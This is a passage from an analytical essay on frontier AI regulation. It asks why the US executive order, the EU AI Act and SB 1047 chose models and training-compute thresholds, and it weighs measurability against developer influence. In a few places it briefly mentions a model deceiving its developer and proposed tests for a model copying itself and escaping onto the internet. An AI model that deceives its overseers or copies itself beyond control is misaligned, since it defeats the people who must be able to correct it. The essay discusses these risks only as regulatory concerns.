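- **Severe risk in some uses:** an assistant that helps design vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would evade them, would need safeguards such as checks on customers' identities.
- **Severe risk:** the developer should not release an assistant that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture. It should protect the model from theft and consider deleting it.

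After release, the developer would repeat a lighter assessment regularly, for example every three months.

Much of the white paper reappeared the following year in SB 1047 and in the EU's duties for models with systemic risk. The resemblance is only modest evidence that lawmakers accepted the paper's argument, because company staff helped write it and the same resemblance would appear if developers had shaped the legislation.

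Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences for releasing a frontier model and possibly for developing one. They wanted licences only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other methods seemed inadequate, and they thought that licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley went further and would have licensed models like GPT-4. The laws that passed don't require licences, but this is weaker evidence against this explanation than it first appears, because a lawmaker could have agreed with all of Anderljung and colleagues' white paper and still not wanted licences yet.

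### The comparison with drug approval

Drug approval is the obvious precedent for a licence to release a model. A company can't sell a medicine until it has tested it properly, and Anderljung and colleagues compared this with requiring a developer to meet safety standards before wide release. A pill's side effects and a model's dangerous abilities are both hard to see from the outside, and the seller has a commercial reason to be optimistic about them. Without testing before release, they may be discovered only when millions of people are already using the product.

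A drug trial, however, tests a substance for a stated purpose, at a stated dose, in a certain kind of patient. A general-purpose model has no set list of purposes to test. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report on approval rules for frontier AI, notes that by May 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Approving such a device is much easier than approving a general-purpose model, because the device's maker can tell the agency what it is for.

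An approved model, unlike an approved drug, can also gain new effects when someone writes a better prompt or connects it to a search engine. Its worst effects may come from a few people who are trying to cause harm, whereas a drug trial mostly measures what happens to patients who take the medicine as directed. Even a large, well-run trial of a model with ordinary users could miss the harm one skilled attacker would cause.

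A model can also be dangerous before its release, whereas a new drug can't do much harm to the public while it stays in the laboratory. A thief could take a model from its developer's computers before any regulator had looked at it, and the developer might use it internally for months. An approval rule that applied only at release would miss both risks. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) had already complained that many proposals failed to confront the technical and strategic realities of building powerful AI safely. Anderljung and colleagues looked for other precedents for oversight before release. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before test flights, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, pass security checks and accept inspections. The pathogen rules are probably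 the closer comparison, since they apply to possession of something dangerous whether or not anyone plans to sell it.

Drug regulators also have established methods for running trials, while tests for dangerous abilities in AI were mostly improvised in 2023 and depended heavily on the tester's skill. *Certified Safe* recommends seriously considering approval rules but lists groundwork to pursue before applying them to frontier models. A licence based on poor tests could itself do harm by reassuring people about a dangerous model.

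### The context a model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, a model's safety depends on where and how people use it, so no one can judge it by examining the model alone. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may contain only a reminder about a deadline. The harm is in the web page or attachment, to which the model has no access. A developer could therefore stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

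They make a similar argument about biological weapons. Instructions are already on the internet, they say, and the hard parts are getting materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Most of the questions a terrorist would ask are ordinary questions about biology. Disinformation doesn't require false statements. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading content on social media had 50 times the effect of false content. A propagandist could therefore ask a scrupulously truthful model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards.

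They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work against phishing regardless of who wrote the message. A company that hosts a model can also review hundreds of requests from one account, which reveals much more about someone's intentions than a single request. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, has published a related analysis comparing interventions in data, models, applications and policies. The institute found even well-run model evaluations insufficient.

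Anderljung and colleagues had already accepted much of the premise when they wrote that the harm in a model's action may depend almost entirely on context that its developer can't see. They gave the example of copywriting, which is useful in a company newsletter and harmful in propaganda. The disagreement is about what follows from this. If a model can't distinguish a student from a terrorist, its refusals are a poor defence, but when its abilities are dangerous enough, that is also a reason to restrict who may use it or not to release it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes supplying the missing context by checking who the user is, for example through a university affiliation. A biologist could then ask questions that the service would refuse from a stranger. This approach works only while a company controls access to the model.

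Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that publishing parameters always makes such a difference. They want regulators to consider marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. With others, they had found that the marginal risk of open models was low for automatically detecting software vulnerabilities but substantial for making intimate images of people without their consent. The finding on vulnerabilities was about the models of early 2024, so it is weak evidence about later ones. Anderljung and colleagues agreed with the principle of marginal risk, and wanted to count an ability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increased the risk.

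Cullen O'Keefe, one of the white paper's six main authors, answered the essay in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He agreed with several of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but rejected the general rule. In his view, some safety measures make sense at the level of the model, and others belong in the surrounding system or the place of use. He thought that choosing between them takes skill and careful thought, and that blanket statements excluding one level don't help.

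The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a model should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are wrong whatever anyone does with them. They also made a correction to their essay that helps O'Keefe's case. They had first listed non-consensual intimate images as an exception too, until a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person in the picture consented. They agreed, but added that many developers sensibly block all nude images anyway. So a safeguard inside the model can be worthwhile even without the context, provided that people lose little when it blocks harmless requests, as is the case with nude images but plainly not with emails.

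Narayanan and Kapoor are most convincing about everyday misuse, where each request looks innocent and someone else can catch the harm later. They say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and some other failures, and they don't examine a model that deceives its own developer. In that case the harm doesn't come from a user's hidden criminal purpose, and outside defences such as email scanners offer little help. O'Keefe's position allows for work on the model in such cases, and in cases of rare, extreme misuse where thousands of people could die if a defence failed. Even Narayanan and Kapoor want experts to test models for new offensive abilities, to give defenders early warning. They would use the results mainly to prepare defences outside the model, whereas Anderljung and colleagues would also use them to decide whether to release it.

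### Limits that the white paper acknowledged

The definition of a frontier model is circular. It covers models that could be dangerous, so someone has to judge whether a model is dangerous before knowing whether the duty to assess danger applies. In their white paper, Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to be able to tell before training whether the rules would apply. They considered several definitions, including one based on compute, but found none fully satisfying. Some of them preferred to define frontier development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities, which would avoid the circularity but might include harmless models.

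They also presented frontier regulation as part of a wider set of policies. It would not replace action on the harms of existing AI, and society would still need other protections against dangerous abilities. For instance, companies that make DNA to order should check whether a customer is ordering part of a dangerous pathogen. They acknowledged that licensing could concentrate power in the few companies that held licences, and that governments could abuse their control over development.

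Their proposal also relied partly on very capable models remaining expensive to build, which would leave regulators with only a handful of developers to supervise. If millions of people could build such models, they wrote, governments might need to put more effort into regulating how models are used and protecting society from dangerous uses.

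## The case that officials chose what they could measure

Anderljung and colleagues could describe a dangerous model, but they couldn't give officials a sure way to recognise one before it existed. Another explanation for the new laws is that, without one, officials who knew little about AI needed something they could measure, and a large training run was one of the few things in the field that they could.

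### What a state can see

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott called this property legibility. A government can tax or regulate only what its officials can identify and record, so it tends to simplify society to make that possible. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) gives two of Scott's examples. Early states replaced local knowledge about who used land and how with official maps that showed each plot and the person who owed tax on it. They also imposed surnames, as the Qin dynasty did in China from the fourth century BCE, so that officials could keep track of people.

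Such records leave things out. Suppose one family grew grain in a field and its neighbours grazed animals there after the harvest. A tax map would show one field with one owner, which is enough for collecting tax but not for settling a dispute about grazing. Much of Scott's book is about government schemes that failed because planners mistook a simplified record for the whole of what they were managing.

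Hadfield, a legal scholar, thinks AI was fairly legible until late 2022. Most systems did one job, such as telling malignant tumours from benign ones, inside a bank, hospital or other organisation that officials already knew how to find. Large language models had no single use, and their developers kept most of what they knew about them as trade secrets. Public researchers couldn't afford to build their own copy of a leading model and experiment on it, the way a regulator can buy a car and crash it.

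### Why a training run is easier to see than a model

A finished model is hard to find. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) rated the inputs to AI training, and the resulting model, on four properties that would help a government. One is excludability, which means that whoever holds the thing can keep others from using it.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
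|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These are Sastry and colleagues' judgements, not measurements, but the last row counts against the claim that officials chose the model because they could see it. A trained model is a file, and running one copy takes relatively little computing power, so Sastry and colleagues expect that finding every computer running it would be extremely difficult.

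Training the model is much harder to hide. Sastry and colleagues mention an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and storage. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the size used to train GPT-4 existed in 2023. The chips came from very few firms. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC depended on. An official who wanted to know who could build a frontier model could start with a short list of chip customers. The model was easier to detect during the few months of training, before it became a file that anyone might copy.

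A satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show what its computers are doing. Most data centres also do work unrelated to AI, so their owners would have to monitor and report how customers used them. Sastry and colleagues recognise that this threatens privacy. Their four properties of computing power also mainly describe hardware, whereas the laws of 2023 and 2024 mostly counted the operations used to train one model. Measuring hardware and counting operations support each other, because anyone who knows a cluster's speed can work out whether it could have trained a model of a given size in the time available.

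### A crude measure with practical advantages

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a metric for regulation. Its most important property, and in their view perhaps the most disputed, is that it tracks risk. A model's error falls smoothly as training compute grows, a pattern known as a scaling law. Lower error tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability can bring greater risk. None of these links is perfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute only a "very crude proxy" for risk.

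The other five properties are about administration. The count is easy to calculate. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and has a commercial reason to get it right because the run will cost millions of dollars. A company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. The count rises with cost, so a high threshold exempts students and small firms. The threshold is also hard to evade, since a developer that cuts its compute to stay under it will get a weaker model unless it also improves its methods.

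Tests of dangerous abilities measure the risk more directly but are worse in nearly every other way. They can show that a model has an ability but can hardly prove that it lacks one. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the score, a developer can pick flattering tests, and nobody can run the tests until the model exists. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), an article from the Institute for Law & AI, adds that two competent testers might reach different conclusions about the same model, and that even a small difference could decide whether the law applied to it.

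Heim and Koessler considered other measures a law could use. Users are easy to count, but only after release. Developers can change the number of parameters with little effect on what the model can do. "Effective compute" would adjust the compute total for improvements in algorithms, but researchers haven't agreed how to calculate it.

Heim and Koessler conclude that a threshold should act only as an initial filter. Because the measure is rough, crossing the threshold should trigger fairly cheap duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model, and the test results should then determine which expensive safeguards the developer needs. A developer should be able to drop precautions triggered by the threshold if its model turns out to be harmless. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before it begins a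 full ecological assessment. Heim and Koessler would not apply a compute threshold to most AI rules, because small models can also discriminate against job applicants or expose private data.

The agreement between these papers carries less weight because Heim was a lead author of both, and Anderljung and Hadfield helped write the earlier one. Both papers also appeared after Biden's order, so they are better evidence that compute was a sensible choice than of why the order's drafters chose it.

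### Counting the operations

For a standard language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. About two, a multiplication and an addition, are needed to produce the model's prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and only those parameters are counted.

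Meta's Llama 3.1 models, released in July 2024, fall on both sides of the EU's line. One has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

This is a little under two thirds of 10^25. The largest model in the family has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

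The larger model's training compute was nearly four times the European threshold and well under the American one. Meta could have calculated this before training began, because a developer chooses the number of parameters and training tokens in advance. By the same formula, the 70-billion-parameter model would have crossed 10^25 with about 24 trillion tokens, and the 405-billion-parameter model would have needed about 41 trillion to reach 10^26.

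An outsider who doesn't know those numbers can estimate the total from the number of chips, the speed they achieved and the length of the run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, so they have most of the data for this calculation.

People still disagree about what to include in a model's training compute. The EU counts the compute used for everything a developer does to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. Fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, so the choice rarely moves a model across a regulatory threshold. But fine-tuning and other improvements after the main run can raise a model's abilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Compute is easy to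 count partly because the count gives these improvements almost no weight.

### What the thresholds cost in 2024

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, converted both thresholds into dollars. He assumed that a developer rented Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour each, and that the chips achieved 40% of their rated speed of about 2,000 trillion low-precision operations a second. Each chip would then perform about 2.9 × 10^18 operations an hour. He added 50% for bugs and failed attempts.

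| | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 3.5 million | 34.7 million |
| Rent at $2 an hour | $6.9 million | $69.4 million |
| With 50% added for problems | $10.4 million | $104 million |

On these assumptions, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy Amazon's 20,000-chip cluster for about ten weeks if nothing went wrong. The figures change with the hardware. Clark also priced the larger run on Nvidia's older A100 chips, at 80 cents per chip per hour and 60% of their rated speed, and got $119 million before allowing for failures.

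These figures cover only the cost of renting computers, and developing a model costs much more in total. GPT-4 reportedly took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $21 million by Clark's method. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that developing it had cost "much more" than $100 million. Clark's method gives a lower figure partly because it covers a single run on newer chips and leaves out salaries and earlier experiments.

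Clark's estimate for 10^25 is also lower than the European Commission's "tens of millions of euros". He thought many companies had already spent more than $10 million on a training run, and guessed that the French company Mistral was among them. He therefore predicted the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. Anthropic had an interest in where the threshold was set, but Clark published his assumptions, so readers can check his calculations. His figure for 10^26 almost matches the $100 million condition in California's SB 1047, so at 2024 prices the bill's two conditions covered roughly the same training runs.

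### Where the two numbers came from

The purpose of the thresholds is better documented than how they were calculated. *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, a September 2024 Associated Press story published by KSL, reports that people who drafted such rules called them an imperfect starting point. They wanted to separate the best existing models from a next generation that might be more powerful. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, defended the 10^26 threshold as a way to exclude models that developers had already tested and that, on current evidence, couldn't cause critical harm.

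Others had already proposed thresholds of about this size. In July 2023, Hadfield and two colleagues suggested starting just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites others who wanted to start above all the models in use, at 10^26 or 10^27. If the reported figure for GPT-4's training compute is right, it falls between the EU threshold of 10^25 and the US threshold of 10^26. That fits the two governments' different aims, and the drafters may simply have rounded GPT-4's figure up in Washington and down in Brussels.

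The claim that officials chose what they could measure is an inference. Biden's order gives no reason for 10^26, and there seems to be no official account of who proposed the figure, which alternatives the drafters rejected, or whether anyone linked it to a particular danger. The EU is more open about its aim, but its reference to "the most advanced models" explains only roughly where the threshold sits, not the exact figure. Nobody seems to have published a calculation showing that a model becomes dangerous at 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

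The order's lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data is even harder to explain. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute is a suitable measure for specialised biological tools, because there is little research linking compute to ability in such tools and data quality matters much more. These tools also need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do, so many more organisations can build them. Officials were plainly worried about biological weapons, and they used the measure they had even where it fitted badly. This is some of the best evidence that measurability influenced the drafting.

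### Registering models so that governments can see them

Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly made the most direct argument from legibility. In July 2023, three months before the order, they proposed a national registry of the most advanced models. A developer would have to register such a model before anyone could legally use it in the country. The developer would tell the government, in confidence, the model's compute, data and number of parameters, what tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. The model wouldn't have to pass any test.

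Hadfield says officials set the threshold at the point where the state could no longer see what developers were building, not where they thought the danger began. This lets a government act without first deciding which experts to believe about the risks. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award in computer science, but Bengio and Hinton think AI could threaten humanity's existence, while LeCun thinks this is ridiculous. A minister who can't settle that disagreement can still ask developers what they are building.

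The proposal had a means of enforcement that Biden's order lacked. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers in many countries must check that a new worker has the right to work. A foreign developer would need to register to sell to them. If one company discovered a dangerous ability that its rivals hadn't tested for, officials could suspend the registration of the rivals' models, and customers would have to stop using them. Hadfield recognises that published parameters are a problem for this scheme, because a firm can download a model and run it privately without buying anything.

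Toner and Fist, two policy researchers in Washington, came to a similar view after running workshops on frontier regulation in the summer of 2023. They thought rules on how to test models or when to release them were premature, because neither the tests nor the agencies were ready. In their view, the government could start getting better information at once, and the office that ran a registry could gradually build the expertise for stricter rules.

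Biden's order was closer to a duty to report than to licensing, which supports the explanation from measurement. A duty to report makes sense if officials weren't sure what they were dealing with and wanted to find out. But companies may also have found reporting easier to accept than a licence, so we can't tell from the order's mildness which consideration mattered more.

### Why measure models at all?

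Ease of measurement explains why officials chose compute over other properties of a model, but it does much less to explain why they focused on models, because governments can count many other things about AI. The EU's Digital Services Act already placed extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Officials could have applied the same test to chatbots, or used revenue or electricity consumption. Compute's great advantage over a user count is that officials can know it before a model is released. That matters only to people who already think that acting after release may be too late, a belief that came from the arguments about dangerous abilities.

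The EU's text reflects both considerations. The legal test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", which are much harder to measure than compute, and exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that it does. If EU lawmakers had cared solely about administrative convenience, they could have made the threshold itself the test.

Lawmakers seem to have used compute as a trigger when they were worried about catastrophes, and other triggers when they were worried about something else. This counts against a stronger version of the explanation, that officials took up the risks of frontier models because they could count those risks. Toner and Fist note that discrimination, disinformation and job losses don't come mainly from the most advanced systems, so a law that covered only large training runs would miss them. Harms that many actors cause together are still harder to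 count. But in the same years lawmakers passed many more rules on particular uses of AI, including rules against discrimination, which is notoriously difficult to measure.

Later American policy suggests that officials would use a better measure if they had one. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes a June 2026 order that includes classified government review of frontier models for up to 30 days before release. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier* quotes Dean Ball, who co-wrote the paper on entity-based regulation, betting that officials were keeping the benchmarking secret to hide that they couldn't agree on a better threshold than 10^26. His remark was a jibe rather than a finding, but it shows how hard the old threshold was to replace.

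### Was the number arbitrary?

Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called 10^26 "an arbitrary threshold" when the order appeared. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer required a model of that size. Sara Hooker, who led the research division of the AI company Cohere, objected that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such a measure as a proxy for risk.

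Part of this charge applies to most legal thresholds. Some 16-year-olds would vote more wisely than some adults, but the law uses age to decide who can vote because age is roughly related to maturity and easy to check. A test of maturity would be slow, disputed and open to abuse. The law firm Cravath (2026) makes a similar point about AI, arguing that if a rule covers only some models, a test with several vague parts would leave developers unsure whether their models were covered and discourage innovation. The line had to be drawn somewhere, and 9 × 10^25 would have been no better justified than 10^26.

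Horowitz's question is also fairly easy to answer, because under Biden's order the developer of a model that could cure cancer would have had to report it but could then have carried on. The objection would be much stronger against a threshold that banned models or made developers wait for a licence. This is why Heim and Koessler insist that high compute should lead only to closer scrutiny.

Hooker's objection is harder to answer because it applies to compute as a measure, not just to where the threshold is set. Age keeps roughly the same relation to maturity from one decade to the next, but the relation between compute and ability changes quickly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take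 about 6 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold. A developer can also improve a model's answers by spending more compute each time someone uses it, and a count of training operations does not include that compute.

A threshold can also change how people behave. Toner and Fist compared compute thresholds to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. They expected heavy regulatory duties to encourage developers to find creative ways of counting their compute.

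Both the order and the EU Act told officials to revise the threshold, but it isn't obvious whether they should raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. But chips are also getting cheaper, and Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually reaches start-ups and universities that couldn't have afforded such a large training run before. Raising the threshold would spare them the paperwork, but officials would then lose track of models that are just as dangerous as when they were more expensive to train.

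## The case that developers shaped the choice

Officials needed someone to explain training compute to them before they could use it as a measure, and in 2023 many of the people who understood it worked for the companies that a law would bind. At a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, Senator Jon Ossoff said that any AI law would need to define what it covered, and asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to "take a stab at it". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record of the hearing, Altman replied that the easiest definition would be a threshold of training compute, which might later have to go up or down. He would have preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, such as help create new biological agents, but thought it would be harder to write. Five months later, Biden's order used a compute threshold.

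This exchange can be seen as cooperation. A senator who lacked technical knowledge asked someone who had it, and that person gave a sensible answer and acknowledged its weaknesses. Developers could also offer governments access to the models themselves, and a government that learns about AI by examining models will tend to write rules about models. But the exchange can also be seen as capture. The head of a leading company was helping to define the scope of its own regulation, and he chose a scope that focused on future models rather than on the products his company was already selling, its market power or its liability for harm.

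Both accounts start from the same facts, and "capture" has no single agreed meaning. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) uses a definition from the scholars Carpenter and Moss, that capture occurs when a regulator advances the interests of an industry or other special interest instead of the public's. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a much wider definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. Altman's answer would count as capture under Dal Bó's definition if it influenced anyone, even if it was excellent advice. A critic using Carpenter and Moss's definition would also have to show that the public did worse as a result, which is harder to prove but is what people usually mean by the accusation.

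*Law Proofing the Future* lists three conditions that make regulatory capture more likely: rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. Frontier AI met all three in 2023. This doesn't help much in choosing between the two accounts, because an honest official would also have turned to OpenAI for help under those conditions.

### What OpenAI and IBM asked the Senate for

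Altman proposed a new federal agency that would license any effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. The agency would set safety tests that a model had to pass before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent auditors would check the results.

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, testified at the same hearing but asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The strictest rules would apply to the riskiest uses, companies would have to assess the effects of those uses, and consumers would have the right to know when they were dealing with a machine. She thought existing regulators could do most of this. Senator Lindsey Graham found it hard to understand how anyone could oppose a new agency for such a powerful technology, and under questioning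 she conceded that some tools might need a licence.

Each proposal suited the company that made it, though this was less obvious for OpenAI's. IBM had no consumer chatbot and mostly helped other businesses use AI. Under rules about how AI is used, a bank that made loans with an IBM tool would carry much of the burden. Altman said the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI itself, Google and the few other leading companies, and that start-ups and open-source projects needed more room.

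The usual reply is that a large firm can bear a burden that would cripple its rivals. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic who also testified, warned that regulation could end up being for show, keeping small companies out but changing nothing else. A high threshold partly addresses this worry, since a start-up with a modest model wouldn't need a licence. But it would need one just when its model became good enough to compete with OpenAI's.

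Altman also told Senator Cory Booker that having few companies at the frontier had a benefit, because officials would have fewer to watch. That view suits his own company, but it isn't only an industry argument. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that drug approval works because the regulator can identify the product and the firm, can see when a firm is running tests, and deals with a manageable number of firms. They suggest, without claiming proof, that approval may depend partly on an industry having only a few large companies. Anyone who wants a licensing system therefore has some reason to tolerate a concentrated industry.

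The best evidence for capture in the hearing is an answer Altman gave to Senator Mazie Hirono. She pointed out that a rule requiring labels on AI-generated images wouldn't need a licensing scheme. He agreed, and said licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can), which he said might take a long time. His most demanding proposal would therefore not have applied to anything OpenAI was selling in May 2023.

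Altman did support some rules for current products, such as labels on generated images, published test results and independent audits. He was vaguer about liability. When Graham asked whether someone harmed by ChatGPT could sue OpenAI, he first said the question was beyond his legal expertise, and then that companies should have clear responsibility. Senator Josh Hawley said federal agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and proposed letting people sue instead. Altman asked whether people couldn't already sue, and agreed that clearer laws would be good.

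If Altman was trying to steer the senators towards distant dangers, he had limited success. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said his biggest nightmare was the loss of jobs. Amy Klobuchar had asked ChatGPT about a polling place and received a made-up address. Marsha Blackburn wanted to know who would pay songwriters. Near the end, Altman remarked that most of the discussion had been about current risks, and said this was appropriate. A later hearing in the series was on election deepfakes, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026).

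Some senators had their own reasons for considering more than regulation of uses. Hirono told Montgomery that the same tool could produce a joke or an election fraud, so she didn't see how a law based on uses would treat them differently. Peter Welch had introduced a bill for a new digital regulator the year before. Graham brought up nuclear power stations, which nobody can build without a licence, and asked Altman to agree with him.

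But the developers' relationship with senators was close enough to worry about. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, records Blumenthal thanking OpenAI and IBM for meeting senators privately and helping to guide their work. Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run the new agency. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend people who could run it. Staffing the agency on OpenAI's recommendations would have been a clear example of what Hawley feared.

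In September, Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework for a licensing law. It adopted Altman's central idea, but its example of a model that would need a licence was GPT-4, which he had wanted to leave out, and it also let people sue developers. The senators seem to have taken the idea of licensing from industry, or from others who were proposing it, then applied it to the products that the capture account says developers were trying to protect and added the liability it says they were trying to avoid.

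Other companies proposed different targets for regulation. Akin's *Senate Judiciary Committee Holds Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate in September that cloud infrastructure providers should need licences. Licensing also had support outside the industry. Carpenter and Ezell list the advocacy groups Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute among its supporters, along with Microsoft.

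### Promises that resembled the executive order

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased parameters, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and research bias and privacy. Four days later, Blumenthal opened another hearing by praising the administration for recognising the need to act, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023).

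Where these promises concerned particular models, they applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any yet released. The text listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as the existing models. The companies therefore promised outside testing only for more powerful future models, which left out those that millions of people were already using.

The duties in the executive order largely resemble what developers had already offered to do, as would be expected if developers had decided what the law would cover.

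| Subject | The companies' promises, July 2023 | Section 4.2 of the order, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More powerful than any yet released | Above 10^26 operations, more than virtually any model then in use |
| Biological weapons, hacking, use of tools, self-copying | Test for these | Report the results of any tests |
| Bias and discrimination | Test for these as well | Not among the interim test subjects |
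| Model parameters | Protect them from theft | Report how they are protected |
| Plans for training | No promise to report them | Report them |
| Large computing clusters | No promise | Owners report location and power |

Both texts left existing models alone, and all four of the order's interim test subjects had counterparts in the promises. The only subject from the promises missing from those tests, bias and discrimination, was the one most clearly about present harm. This fits the capture account, although the order dealt with civil rights elsewhere. The last two rows fit less well, because the companies hadn't offered to tell the government about training runs in advance or to report clusters.

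Another reason the resemblance doesn't prove company influence is that the White House negotiated the July commitments, so its officials had a hand in both texts. The companies may have set the limits and the officials later copied them, or the officials may have already known what they wanted, got it voluntarily in July because that was quick, and made part of it compulsory in October. The companies had said their promises would last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, which suggests that both sides expected regulation to follow.

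### Safety policies and access to models

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Chinese, Korean, French and Emirati developers as well as American ones. Each promised to publish a policy stating what level of severe risk from its models would be intolerable, how it would test for that risk, and what it would do as a model approached the limit. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that limit.

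Here the developers' influence is much easier to trace. Anthropic published a policy of this type in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind released its own a few days before the summit. Governments then asked the rest of the industry to adopt the same format. The companies also kept the power to set their own limits, though under the commitments they were expected to consider the views of governments and other outsiders.

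The Seoul commitments help explain the duties that followed, such as the safety protocol in SB 1047, which looks a lot like a company policy with legal force. They can't explain why lawmakers chose models as the trigger, because Biden's order and the political agreement on the EU Act both came earlier.

Access to models more directly affected what governments could study. In June 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute that November. In August 2024, its American counterpart signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. That autumn, the two institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its public release.

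A developer can arrange this kind of access by itself because it owns the model and can quickly open an account for government testers. It can't offer the same view of how a hospital or a bank uses the model, because the records belong to the customer and often concern patients or borrowers. So officials would learn much more about models than about uses by cooperating with developers, even if every company acted in good faith and no one tried to steer the outcome.

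The arrangement also depended on the companies' goodwill. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not yet let the British institute test their models before release. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a drug regulator is in a stronger position because a pharmaceutical company makes most of its profit from new products, each of which needs approval. Even a rich company therefore has good reason to maintain good relations with the regulator. Neither safety institute could block a release, and a developer that disappointed one of them would lose little except some goodwill.

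AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece from a Dutch research programme, argues that testing under company control is worse than useless. It compares OpenAI to the Peanut Corporation of America, whose chief executive had staff retest contaminated peanuts until the result came back negative. Nine people died, even though the company had been part of a certification system. The comparison is harsh, and the piece gives no example of a developer faking a safety test. But the peanut case is a good argument for having somebody else run the tests, which the agreements with the two institutes at least began to do.

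### Who wrote the white paper

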